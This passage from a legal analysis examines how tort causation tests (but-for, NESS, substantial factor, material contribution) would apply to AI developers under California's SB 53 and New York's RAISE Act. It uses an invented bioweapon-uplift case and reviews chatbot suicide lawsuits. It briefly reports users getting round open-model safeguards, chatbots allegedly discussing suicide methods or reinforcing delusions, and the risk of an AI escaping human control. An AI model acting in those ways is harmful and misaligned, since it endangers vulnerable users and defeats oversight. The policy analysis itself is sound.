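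How much the camper pays is a separate question. Sebok's *Damages* explains that the Restatement's later work on remedies makes two wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages, and deals separately with a wrongful cause paired with an innocent one. This could matter to B's developer, because A's developer may have done nothing wrong. A might have had sensible safeguards that the attackers defeated.

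Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed a more general solution in 1985. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, he defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The set must be drawn from conditions that were actually present, which here included the first camper's fire, the other fire, dry timber and a wind towards the house. The first camper's fire, the timber and the wind were together enough to burn the house, but the timber and the wind alone were not. His fire is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other one.

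NESS also covers causes too weak to produce the harm alone. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) recounts an example from the Restatement in which three people independently lean on a car at the same moment and it rolls off a cliff. None of them could have moved it alone, but any two could, so no single person was necessary or sufficient. Each person is still a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three are causes under NESS. The Restatement reaches the same result in a comment to section 27.

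Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's NESS account the most successful and influential recent work in the area, and thought that no criticism up to then had undermined its central idea. NESS has influenced scholars more than judges. The article on Scots law, for example, recommends it to Scottish courts as a promising alternative to their current approach.

### A cause that never got its turn

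The order of events matters under NESS. Suppose the first fire burns the house down at noon and the second arrives at one o'clock, after the house is gone. The house would have burned that day anyway, so the first fire fails a simple but-for test. Under NESS it is still a cause, because it belongs to a set of conditions that was complete at noon. The second fire is not a cause, because it could burn the house only if the house were still standing when it arrived. Lawyers say the first fire *preempted* the second.

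The case of attackers who use only B is similar. A could have given them the same help, but they never asked, so only B's help was among the conditions actually present. Under NESS, B is a cause of the attack if its help was a necessary part of what the attackers actually did, and B's developer can't defend itself by arguing that the attackers might have done it another way.

Section 27 fits this case less well because it is meant for causes that operate together, and an unused model contributes nothing. A court that relied only on sections 26 and 27 might therefore return to the but-for test and accept that A was enough.

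The claimant could reply by describing the harm more precisely. Everyone dies eventually, but courts readily find that a driver caused a death, because the victim would not otherwise have died that day. If the attackers would have needed three months longer to reach the same point with A, B was a but-for cause of the March attack, though perhaps not of there being an attack at all. This reply fails if A would have produced the same answers on the same afternoon.

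### California's "substantial factor"

California courts usually ask juries whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines this as a factor that "a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

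The case law that accompanies the instruction sets a low threshold for "substantial". The contribution must be more than negligible or theoretical, but even a very minor force counts if it does cause harm. The California Supreme Court adopted the test partly to help claimants who would lose under the but-for test. It has criticised defendants who use the word "substantial" to escape responsibility when their conduct was clearly a but-for cause. If the attackers would have failed without B, its developer gains little by showing that B's contribution was small.

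The instruction has an optional last sentence that brings back the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct. Leaving the sentence out can be a legal error. In a 1994 case against General Motors, the company had evidence that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles even without the alleged defect in the car. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that defence.

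"Conduct" here means the culpable act, such as negligence or a defect in a product. For an AI developer, this may be narrower than releasing the model. If B's developer was at fault only for removing a filter, the jury should compare B without the filter to B with it. A is available in both cases. The claimant would have to show that the filter would have prevented the attack, which might mean showing that the attackers would not have switched to A when B refused.

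A judge omits the optional sentence when the case involves what the instruction calls concurrent independent causes. These are forces that operate independently and at the same time, each sufficient to cause the harm, like the fires. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds*, a tobacco case, a California appeal court extended the idea to more than two causes where some combinations of them would be enough. This rule would cover the three people leaning on the car.

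Under this instruction, B's developer may do better if the attackers used only B than if they used both models. If they got complete help from both A and B, the judge should omit the sentence, and B's developer can't rely on A having been enough. If they used only B, then A was not operating, so the sentence would seem to stay in, and the developer can argue that A would have led to the same attack. This difference is hard to defend. The standard instruction doesn't cover preempted alternatives, but a court could avoid the problem by treating them as irrelevant, as NESS does.

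A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), covers negligence that combines with another cause of the harm. A defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. This defeats the argument that A also helped, but doesn't clearly defeat the argument that A would have helped if the attackers had asked.

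Other states are moving away from the phrase "substantial factor". Garmisa (2021) reports that the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, persuaded by the Restatement's decision to drop the phrase, chose the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. A developer sued in both states over the same attack could therefore face different tests.

### Asbestos and contribution to risk

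California has a special rule for asbestos, where the but-for test requires evidence that nobody can provide. Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years, breathed dust from several companies' asbestos products and died of lung cancer. He had also smoked about a pack a day for at least 30 years. One of the products was Kaylo, insulation that Owens-Illinois made from 1948 to 1958. Medical experts could testify that the risk of cancer rose with the total dose of asbestos, but could not say which fibres had started the tumour.

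In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court decided that Charles Rutherford's family did not have to identify which asbestos fibres caused his cancer. They only had to show, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to Kaylo, the company's asbestos insulation, was a substantial factor in the total dose he had inhaled, and so in his risk of developing cancer. Owens-Illinois could be found a cause even though the jury assigned it only 1.2% of the fault. The family's net judgment against the company included $177,047 for economic losses and $2,160 for other losses.

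The court refused to go further and make each company prove that its product was harmless. California had shifted the burden of proof in that way in *Summers v. Tice*, after two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one pellet hit him in the eye. Only one of them could have fired the pellet, but both were at fault and both were in court. Section 28 of the Restatement has a similar rule. Asbestos cases are different because they involve many more suppliers, often not all in court, and the suppliers' products are not equally dangerous. The same is true of AI models. If the surviving evidence showed only that the attackers had used either A or B, a victim would have the best chance of shifting the burden by suing both developers and proving both at fault.

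The *Rutherford* rule has two limits that matter for AI. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) tells judges not to use the asbestos instruction for any other kind of claim. The claimant must also prove exposure to the defendant's product. The notes to the instruction quote an earlier case: "If there has been no exposure, there is no causation." A company is therefore not liable to a worker if its asbestos never reached them.

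The California Supreme Court knew of only one situation in which it had excused claimants from proving exposure. About 200 companies had made DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and daughters who developed cancer years later often could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The companies had used an identical formula, so the court allowed liability according to market share. AI models don't share a formula, and two models may differ greatly in what they refuse and what they get wrong.

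### "Material contribution" in Britain and Canada

SB 53's wording is closer to the British phrase "material contribution" than to "substantial factor", the phrase in California's own jury instruction. In *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies*, an email discussion among tort scholars, Wright (2011) took the two phrases to have much the same intended meaning, a causal contribution that is more than legally negligible and need not be a but-for cause. He also complained that neither phrase makes clear what counts as a contribution. In the same discussion, Sandy Steel traced "material contribution" to nineteenth-century Scottish nuisance cases.

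The leading modern case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1956. Wardlaw worked in a steel foundry and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer had no practical way to prevent it. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction equipment the employer had failed to maintain. Wardlaw could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinding machines. The judges held that he only had to prove that this dust had materially contributed to his disease. Lord Reid explained that any contribution was material unless it was so trivial that the law would ignore it.

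In *Bonnington*, the wrongful dust contributed to the *damage*, because Wardlaw's disease built up from all the dust in his lungs. Lawyers still disagree about whether the case is an exception to the but-for test, since the extra dust may have made the disease worse than it would otherwise have been. An attack, by contrast, usually either succeeds or fails. B might have improved the attackers' plan without affecting whether they succeeded, and *Bonnington* doesn't clearly settle that situation.

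*McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) concerned a contribution to *risk*. McGhee cleaned brick kilns and developed dermatitis. His employer was at fault for failing to provide showers, though not for the brick dust itself, so he cycled home with the dust still on his skin. The doctors could testify that washing would have reduced his risk, but not that it would probably have prevented the disease. The House of Lords nevertheless allowed his claim.

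The House of Lords later limited *McGhee* in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A hospital had given a premature baby too much oxygen, which was one of several possible causes of his blindness. The court refused to treat the added risk as proof that the oxygen had caused the blindness. The other possible causes were different conditions common in premature babies, whereas brick dust was the only possible cause in *McGhee*.

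*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) is the best-known case on risk. Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. Under the but-for test, each employer could have avoided liability by arguing that another's asbestos might have been the cause. The House of Lords held that each was liable if it had materially increased the risk. In 2006 the House limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma within months.

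The Supreme Court of Canada set a narrower rule in *Clements v Clements* (2012). A man was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast, with his wife as passenger, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre. The crash severely injured her. The trial judge thought that science could not establish whether she would have escaped injury at a proper speed and load, and so held the husband liable for contributing to the risk. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and sent the case back, because the husband was the only wrongdoer. It held that contribution to risk could replace but-for cause only where the claimant would have escaped injury but for the wrongdoing of two or more people, any of whom might have caused it, and could not show which of them did.

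Under these cases, the evidence about A and B would determine which rule applied. If the attackers' chat records show B correcting their protocol, B contributed to the attack itself, and the risk rule is unnecessary. If the records show that they used only A, B did not contribute to the attack, although its release had made attacks in general more likely. The risk rule would matter if investigators knew that the attackers had used one of the two models but couldn't tell which. That is more likely with open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers, leaving the developer with no record.

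Even then, the *Clements* rule would require both developers to have been at fault, and the victim to show that the attack would not have happened without their combined fault. That might be hard to show in the invented case, where some groups succeed with only search engines and textbooks.

### When there are thousands of contributors

*Paroline* is an extreme example of the problem of dispensable contributors. Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in the case as Amy. Thousands of other people had possessed images of her. She sought nearly $3.4 million from Paroline for treatment and lost income, under a federal law that requires offenders to compensate their victims.

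Amy could not show that her losses would have been smaller without Paroline, because thousands of others would still have seen the images and she did not know who he was. His possession of two images was also not sufficient to cause all her losses. Since neither of the usual tests for causation worked, her lawyers used the reasoning about the car and the cliff to argue that he was a cause of the whole loss.

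The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it would be wrong to leave a person without compensation merely because many people had harmed her. But the majority called these alternative tests a kind of legal fiction, and thought that using them to hold one offender responsible for the acts of thousands went too far. It told courts to order an amount that was neither severe nor token and that reflected the offender's "relative role" in causing the losses. Courts could consider how many other offenders there were and whether this one had distributed the images, but the majority refused to prescribe a formula.

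If attackers had consulted dozens of models that each supplied a little of what they needed, the developer of any one of them could make Paroline's argument that its model was dispensable. Under the majority's reasoning, this would reduce the developer's share but not eliminate it. The opinion also mentions a Restatement rule that can excuse a contributor whose part "pales by comparison" with the others. The developer of a model that only translated a few words of jargon might qualify. The comparison with *Paroline* does not hold if the attackers never used the model, because nobody disputed that Paroline had possessed the images.

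### Whether "A was enough" is an answer

The table applies the tests to two versions of the attack. In both, B's developer was at fault, and A could have provided everything that the attackers got from B. The entries are predictions based on the doctrines, because the cases behind those doctrines concern fires, dust and images rather than AI models.

| Test | Attackers used only B | Attackers used both, and each gave enough help |
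|---|---|---|
| But-for cause (Restatement section 26) | Yes, if A would have led to the same attack | Yes |
| Multiple sufficient causes (section 27) | Probably yes, because A was not operating | No |
| NESS | No | No |
| Substantial factor (CACI 430) | Probably yes, if the judge includes the optional sentence | No |
| Material contribution to damage (*Bonnington*) | Unclear | Probably no |
| Contribution to risk (*Fairchild*, *Clements*) | Test does not apply, because the source of the help is known | Test does not apply, for the same reason |
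| Relative role (*Paroline*) | No | No, but A's part may reduce the amount |

In a third version, the attackers needed both models, perhaps because B planned the work and A solved a problem in the laboratory. A alone would not have been enough, so B is a but-for cause. This is true of 10 successes in the invented case, and the tests give different answers only for the other 60.

For those 60, the developer also needs evidence that A would have given the help. Williams and colleagues suggest that attackers might not switch to a competitor's model because they may not know it can help them or may find it harder to use, especially if it is an open-weight model they have to run themselves. If either is true of a group, A was not enough for that group, even if A scores as well as B in every test.

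### The five asbestos mines

Williams and colleagues use an asbestos example to warn AI developers against relying on each other's failures. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. None of the mines protects its workers. Each company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would still have made the worker ill. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable anyway. They present this as a possible legal risk for AI developers, not as a full legal analysis.

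The example is a good objection to the but-for test because five companies together cause a death that, under the test, none of them causes individually. The NESS test handles it in the same way as the car, because exposure at any two mines forms a sufficient set to which each exposure is necessary. The California decision in *Major* also supports this analysis.

The worker's five exposures are a less convincing analogy for an attack with AI help, because all five reached the worker, while attackers may have used only one of five available models. The other four models would then be like mines where the worker never worked, and their developers would not be liable under any of the tests above.

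The analogy is also imperfect for the developer of the model the attackers used. Its defence is that the attackers would have gone to another model, which is like a mine owner arguing that the worker would have found a job at another dangerous mine. This is a preemption argument, which the five-mines example doesn't address. The argument fails under NESS but may succeed under the but-for test.

The analogy fits best when attackers use several models in the same project, which is plausible if the models have different strengths. It also fits harms that accumulate across many users and models better than it fits a single weapon. Williams and colleagues introduce it with the example of several models helping to create non-consensual intimate images of the same person, where each model's output actually reaches the victim.

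### What carries over to SB 53

SB 53 does not adopt any of these tests, and no rule obliges a court to import one. The strongest reason to look to tort law is that the statute uses the verb "contribute". In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court read "results from" in a federal drug law as requiring a but-for cause, and observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a weaker test. *Burrage* does not control the meaning of a California statute, but a court might reasonably infer from the word "contribute" that B can contribute to an attack without being indispensable to it.

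The word "materially" is less helpful to a developer than it may appear. If a court gave it the meaning it had in *Bonnington*, any contribution that was more than trivial would be enough. California's substantial-factor cases set a similarly low threshold. A developer could respond that SB 53 is about catastrophes, so the word should set a higher threshold there. The tort cases don't rule out that reading, because the judges were interpreting different words for a different purpose.

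Courts relaxed the but-for test mainly to avoid leaving injured people without compensation. Before a model is released, it hasn't injured anyone, so that reason doesn't apply. But a finding of cause in tort can make a company pay for a death, whereas a finding under SB 53 that B could materially contribute to a catastrophe mainly affects what the developer must assess, disclose and report. A court could therefore accept a weaker causal link under SB 53 without the unfairness that worried the majority in *Paroline*.

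Before release there is also no particular attack to apply the tests to, so B's developer can only estimate how often each version of events would occur. Tort law's burden of proof doesn't carry over either. In tort, a claimant who can't prove cause loses, but a developer writing its risk assessment faces no claimant, and the statute has no rule that missing evidence counts in the developer's favour.

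A developer can still use the tests to make forecasts. Suppose it predicts that in 40 of the 70 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, the attackers would take a vital step from B. Without B, they would have failed in 10 of those 40 and could have got the step from A in the other 30. On a but-for reading, B contributes to 10 attacks, which is the familiar increase of 1 percentage point. On a NESS reading, it contributes to 40, or 4 percentage points. Both calculations include A in the baseline, so choosing that baseline does not settle which figure SB 53 requires. Comparing groups that have both models with groups that have only A can produce an estimate of the 10, but finding the other 30 requires a record of which model people rely on when they have both.

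## When another person commits the crime

Even if a court accepts that the attackers would have failed without model B, B's developer can still argue that somebody else chose to commit mass murder, and that a deliberate crime makes the criminal alone responsible. Courts once accepted this argument fairly readily. Today they are more likely to consider whether the crime was one of the dangers the defendant should have guarded against.

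### When a crime ends the supplier's responsibility

A *superseding cause* is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Two American railway cases show when a crime counts as one. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline in Louisville, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no reason to expect arson. In *Brower v. New York Central* (1918), a train hit a wagon and left the driver too stunned to guard his goods, which thieves then took. The railway had to pay for the goods because it could have foreseen the theft, as shown by the detectives it had put on the same train to protect its own freight.

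The two results differ because theft was foreseeable and arson, in the court's view, was not. A crime is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised that kind of crime as a real possibility, even without knowing who would commit it or when. An AI developer would struggle to deny that the use of its model for biological weapons was foreseeable if it had tested the model for that use, and a claimant could quote the risk summaries it published under SB 53.

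Foreseeability alone doesn't make a defendant liable. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In a standard example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. The adult was careless because the child might shoot someone. The broken toe didn't result from that risk, so the adult isn't liable for it. Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's act comes between the carelessness and the harm.

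Suppose B's developer was careless to remove a filter on virology questions. An attack by people who used the unfiltered answers is within the risk that made the removal careless. If a user learned enough from those answers to bluff his way into a laboratory job and then embezzled money there, the theft would be outside that risk, even if he would not have got the job without B.

Section 449 of an older version of the Restatement states the rule on crimes most directly. If the likelihood of a crime makes the defendant's conduct negligent, the crime does not excuse the defendant. A building manager who leaves the master key on an unattended desk can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar who used it. Otherwise nobody could enforce a duty to guard against burglary, because breaching that duty causes harm only if a burglary follows.

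The developer may still argue that it had no such duty. Tort law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, although a hotel may have to protect its guests. The claimant would reply that the developer did more than stand by, because it supplied something that made the crime easier. Sellers of ordinary goods are in a similar position. A gun dealer may be liable for entrusting a gun to a customer who has just threatened to shoot his brother, but a dealer with no such warning usually isn't liable just because some buyers commit crimes. An AI developer often knows less than a gun dealer about any one customer, but may know more about what its product can help a criminal do.

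### New York's "intervening human actor" clause

New York's legislature tried to put some of these principles into a statute. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. Harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of these conditions were met:

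- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm
- the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct

The clause mattered most for weapons, because the other half of the definition covered models acting without meaningful human intervention.

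The act did not define **"substantial factor"**, a phrase from tort law, and unlike SB 53 it did not exclude public information. If B's developer wanted to point to textbooks or to model A, it would therefore have had to argue that their availability made B's help less than a substantial factor. It could have cited A just as it could a textbook, because the act did not rule out comparisons with other AI models. But a judge who followed the usual tort cases might have found B's help substantial even though A could have provided the same help.

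Requiring that the crime be foreseeable as a "probable" consequence is more demanding than requiring ordinary foreseeability, which can include fairly unlikely events. Any particular user of B is very unlikely to attempt a biological attack, but with many millions of users it may be probable that at least one will. The clause did not specify which probability mattered, but it did refer to the person's conduct, not to the success of the plan. If an attempt was probable, the developer could not easily have escaped the clause by showing that only 7% of attempts succeed.

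Whether the conduct was "reasonably preventable" depends on which conduct is meant. If it was the attack, B's developer could have argued that refusing to help would only have sent the attackers to A. If it was the misuse of B, a good filter would have prevented it regardless of A. The first reading favours the developer, but the words "or mitigated" weaken its argument, because losing B in the invented case would have cut a group's chance of success from 7% to 6%, which is a kind of mitigation.

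The last condition could also have weakened the 2025 act's ban on large developers releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If no reasonable safeguard could stop people from misusing a model, the harm they did with it would arguably not have been "critical harm", and the ban would not have applied where it was most needed. A court could have avoided this by treating restricted access as a security measure, so that harm from an unrestricted release counted as preventable.

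No court had to decide, because the clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one that has no clause on intervening human actors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments also removed the ban on deployment.

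The definition that New York took from SB 53 has rough counterparts to two of the old conditions, in the words "foreseeable and material" and "materially contribute", though the attacker's conduct no longer has to be probable. It has no counterpart to the condition on prevention. That makes sense in a disclosure law, since the public has at least as much interest in hearing about a danger that the developer can't prevent.

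The new definition also makes it hard to argue that an attacker's decision always ends the developer's part in the harm. One of its categories is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, which implies that someone else is creating or releasing it. The amended act does let a large developer assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, but the 2025 act already had nearly the same provision alongside the clause, so legislators did not add it as a replacement. Neither version lets victims sue for violations of the act, so a victim seeking compensation would have to rely on other law.

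### A murder manual and a social network

Besides negligence, a victim might claim *aiding and abetting*, for which someone who knowingly helps a wrongdoer may be liable. Two American cases show how much this liability depends on the helper's state of mind.

In March 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him because he wanted the $2 million that Trevor had received in a legal settlement. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin. A trial judge ruled that the First Amendment protected the book and dismissed the claim, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). Judge Luttig's opinion held that the First Amendment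 did not bar liability for a publisher that gave detailed instructions with the purpose of helping people commit murder.

To get a quick ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded that it had meant criminals to use the book and that it had assisted Perry in these murders. These concessions left little room to argue that Perry could have learned the same things elsewhere. But Luttig added that a jury could find assistance even without them, because Perry had bought the book and his methods matched it so closely. He compared Perry's actions with the book's instructions, but did not compare the book with other sources.

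He had some material for that second comparison, since Perry had also used another Paladin book, on silencers, and *Hit Man* itself directed readers to magazines, law enforcement handbooks and other publishers. Luttig described those referrals while showing how thorough the manual was. If anything, they counted against Paladin, because telling a would-be killer where to find more help also assists him.

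Luttig gave weight to how people obtained *Hit Man*. Readers generally had to send for Paladin's catalogue, choose the book from it and order by post. He thought a jury could infer from this, and from the book's content, that Paladin was in effect selling only to murderers and would-be murderers. The limited distribution was evidence of Paladin's intent, not of whether Perry had alternatives.

The developer of a general-purpose model is in a much better position than Paladin. Most people use such a model lawfully, and a developer that trains it to refuse questions about weapons is plainly not trying to help attackers. Luttig also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes rule out liability based only on foreseeing or knowing that readers could misuse information, especially for those who publish to large general audiences. A developer could use that warning even against a negligence claim,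 if the court treated the model's answers as protected speech. No jury considered whether the murders had depended on the manual. Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book, according to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an article from IBPA, a publishers' trade association.

The second case concerned a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, even if true, did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack.

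Under the statute, the companies were liable only if they had knowingly given substantial assistance. To judge whether assistance is substantial, the Court drew on six factors from an earlier case: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. The availability of similar help elsewhere is not one of the six, though a defendant might raise it when arguing about the amount of help.

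When the Court called the platforms "generally available", it was referring to the companies' own services, not their competitors'. ISIS had used services open to billions of people, on the same terms as everyone else. The Court compared them with email and mobile phones, whose providers don't become accomplices whenever criminals use them. The comparison was about blame, not whether ISIS could have used telephones instead. The Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes Justice Thomas's remark that such providers are not generally culpable merely for serving "the public writ large".

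The Court criticised the lower court for concentrating on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of on whether the companies had culpably taken part in the attack. By that reasoning, a large uplift from model B would not by itself make its developer an accomplice. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant that clearly meant to help may be liable even if it gave less help, and a small uplift would not necessarily excuse a developer.

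A claim about B could be stronger than the Alassaf family's in two ways. The family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack, whereas chat records might show B correcting an attacker's protocol line by line. B would also have written those corrections itself, while the platforms mostly passed on what other people had posted. Proving that the developer knowingly took part would still be difficult, unless it had ignored warnings about that user. The ruling interprets a terrorism statute and doesn't settle what counts as negligence, but developers sued for negligence are likely to cite its observation that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal purposes.

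### Lawsuits over chatbots

Some families have sued AI companies over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. Most of the early cases concern suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide much like a crime, as a deliberate act that usually ended other people's responsibility, so these families face a similar problem.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Google and the company behind a role-playing chatbot, alleging that the chatbot's design had made her son dependent on it and led to his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go forward. She was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims arose from its design rather than the ideas it expressed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to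 settle in January 2026.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had weakened the relevant safeguards. In its answer in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' claims are only allegations.

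A man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, and in December 2025 her estate sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

These complaints describe a different kind of causation from the pathogen case, where the attackers already want to kill people and lack the means. The claimants mainly allege that conversations with a chatbot affected what a person believed or wanted, so showing that the information was public would answer only part of the claim. A library book may describe methods of suicide, but it can't reply to a boy who is thinking of telling his mother. A company could still argue that the person would have done the same without the chatbot, but it would need evidence about that person's state of mind.

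### Availability and reasonable care

In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove both that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Suppose a pharmacist sells poison to a man who has said he wants to kill his wife. If the pharmacy next door would have sold it to him anyway, his wife might have died regardless. That matters to causation, but it is very weak evidence that the first pharmacist took reasonable care.

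The availability of an alternative has some bearing on care, because it affects how much good a precaution would do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a filter would make B useless to attackers. In the invented case, where each successful attack kills 1,000 people, the filter would prevent 45 expected deaths per attempt without A, but only 10 with A. The developer could therefore argue that A's presence makes an expensive filter harder to justify. But with 10 expected deaths per attempt, leaving the filter out would be reasonable only if it were very expensive or attempts were very rare.

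The argument is much stronger for information that really is easy to find. A filter that hid the incubation periods of common diseases would inconvenience doctors and students but barely delay an attacker, who could look them up in a textbook. Leaving such facts unfiltered is consistent with reasonable care, largely because they are so easy to find.

B's developer can't prove that it was careful just by showing that A's developer was equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If A gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, that may help B's developer dispute causation, but it may also mean both companies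 were negligent.

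## Choosing what the model is compared with

The main argument for a marginal test is that it focuses on the dangers that a decision about the model can change. A developer could instead judge model B on everything people could do with it, which requires no baseline. But B would then fail for reciting a Wikipedia article on anthrax, even though withholding B would leave the article online.

People can often compare risks they can't measure in full, and this practical argument also applies to risks that aren't catastrophic. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. An organisation may not know how often either one goes wrong, because the outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known, but it can still look for differences between the two. However, the method suits cases where one option replaces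 the other, and B would not replace A.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. Without AI, the risk of such an escape would be zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, "B raises the risk by a sixth" means little unless the developer also gives the baseline of 60 expected deaths per attempt.

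### Six steps and an example

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure for open-weight models, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their two worked examples is the use of image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram make pictures of public figures or people they know.
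2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping tools. A single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. The older software was already widespread and ran on ordinary devices, but online platforms could remove the images, and a nonprofit organisation coordinated takedowns.
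4. Look for evidence of added risk. Someone can fine-tune an open model to produce images of a particular person and then share it, after which other people need little skill. Users can also easily get round an open model's safeguards. Several real cases had already caused harm.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Some of these models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Acting against models tailored to make such images, and against the images themselves, is more practical.
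6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already released will remain open to misuse even if later ones have better safeguards, and the images can spread on small or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk, although people had been making such pictures for years. A developer therefore can't establish that its model adds little just by showing that the harm was already possible. The model may make the harm much easier to cause, or let people cause it who previously lacked the skill.

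They reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. In February 2024, they judged the added risk to be low because attackers already had good tools for finding flaws and defenders could use the new models too. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Astra is not an open-weight model, so this doesn't refute the 2024 finding, but the finding's assumptions should be checked again before anyone reuses it.

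When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published analyses of misuse, they found six incomplete. They said those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that their procedure can't weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A finding of low marginal risk is therefore not enough to justify a release, even when the assessor has followed every step.

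### Waiting until the marginal risk is known

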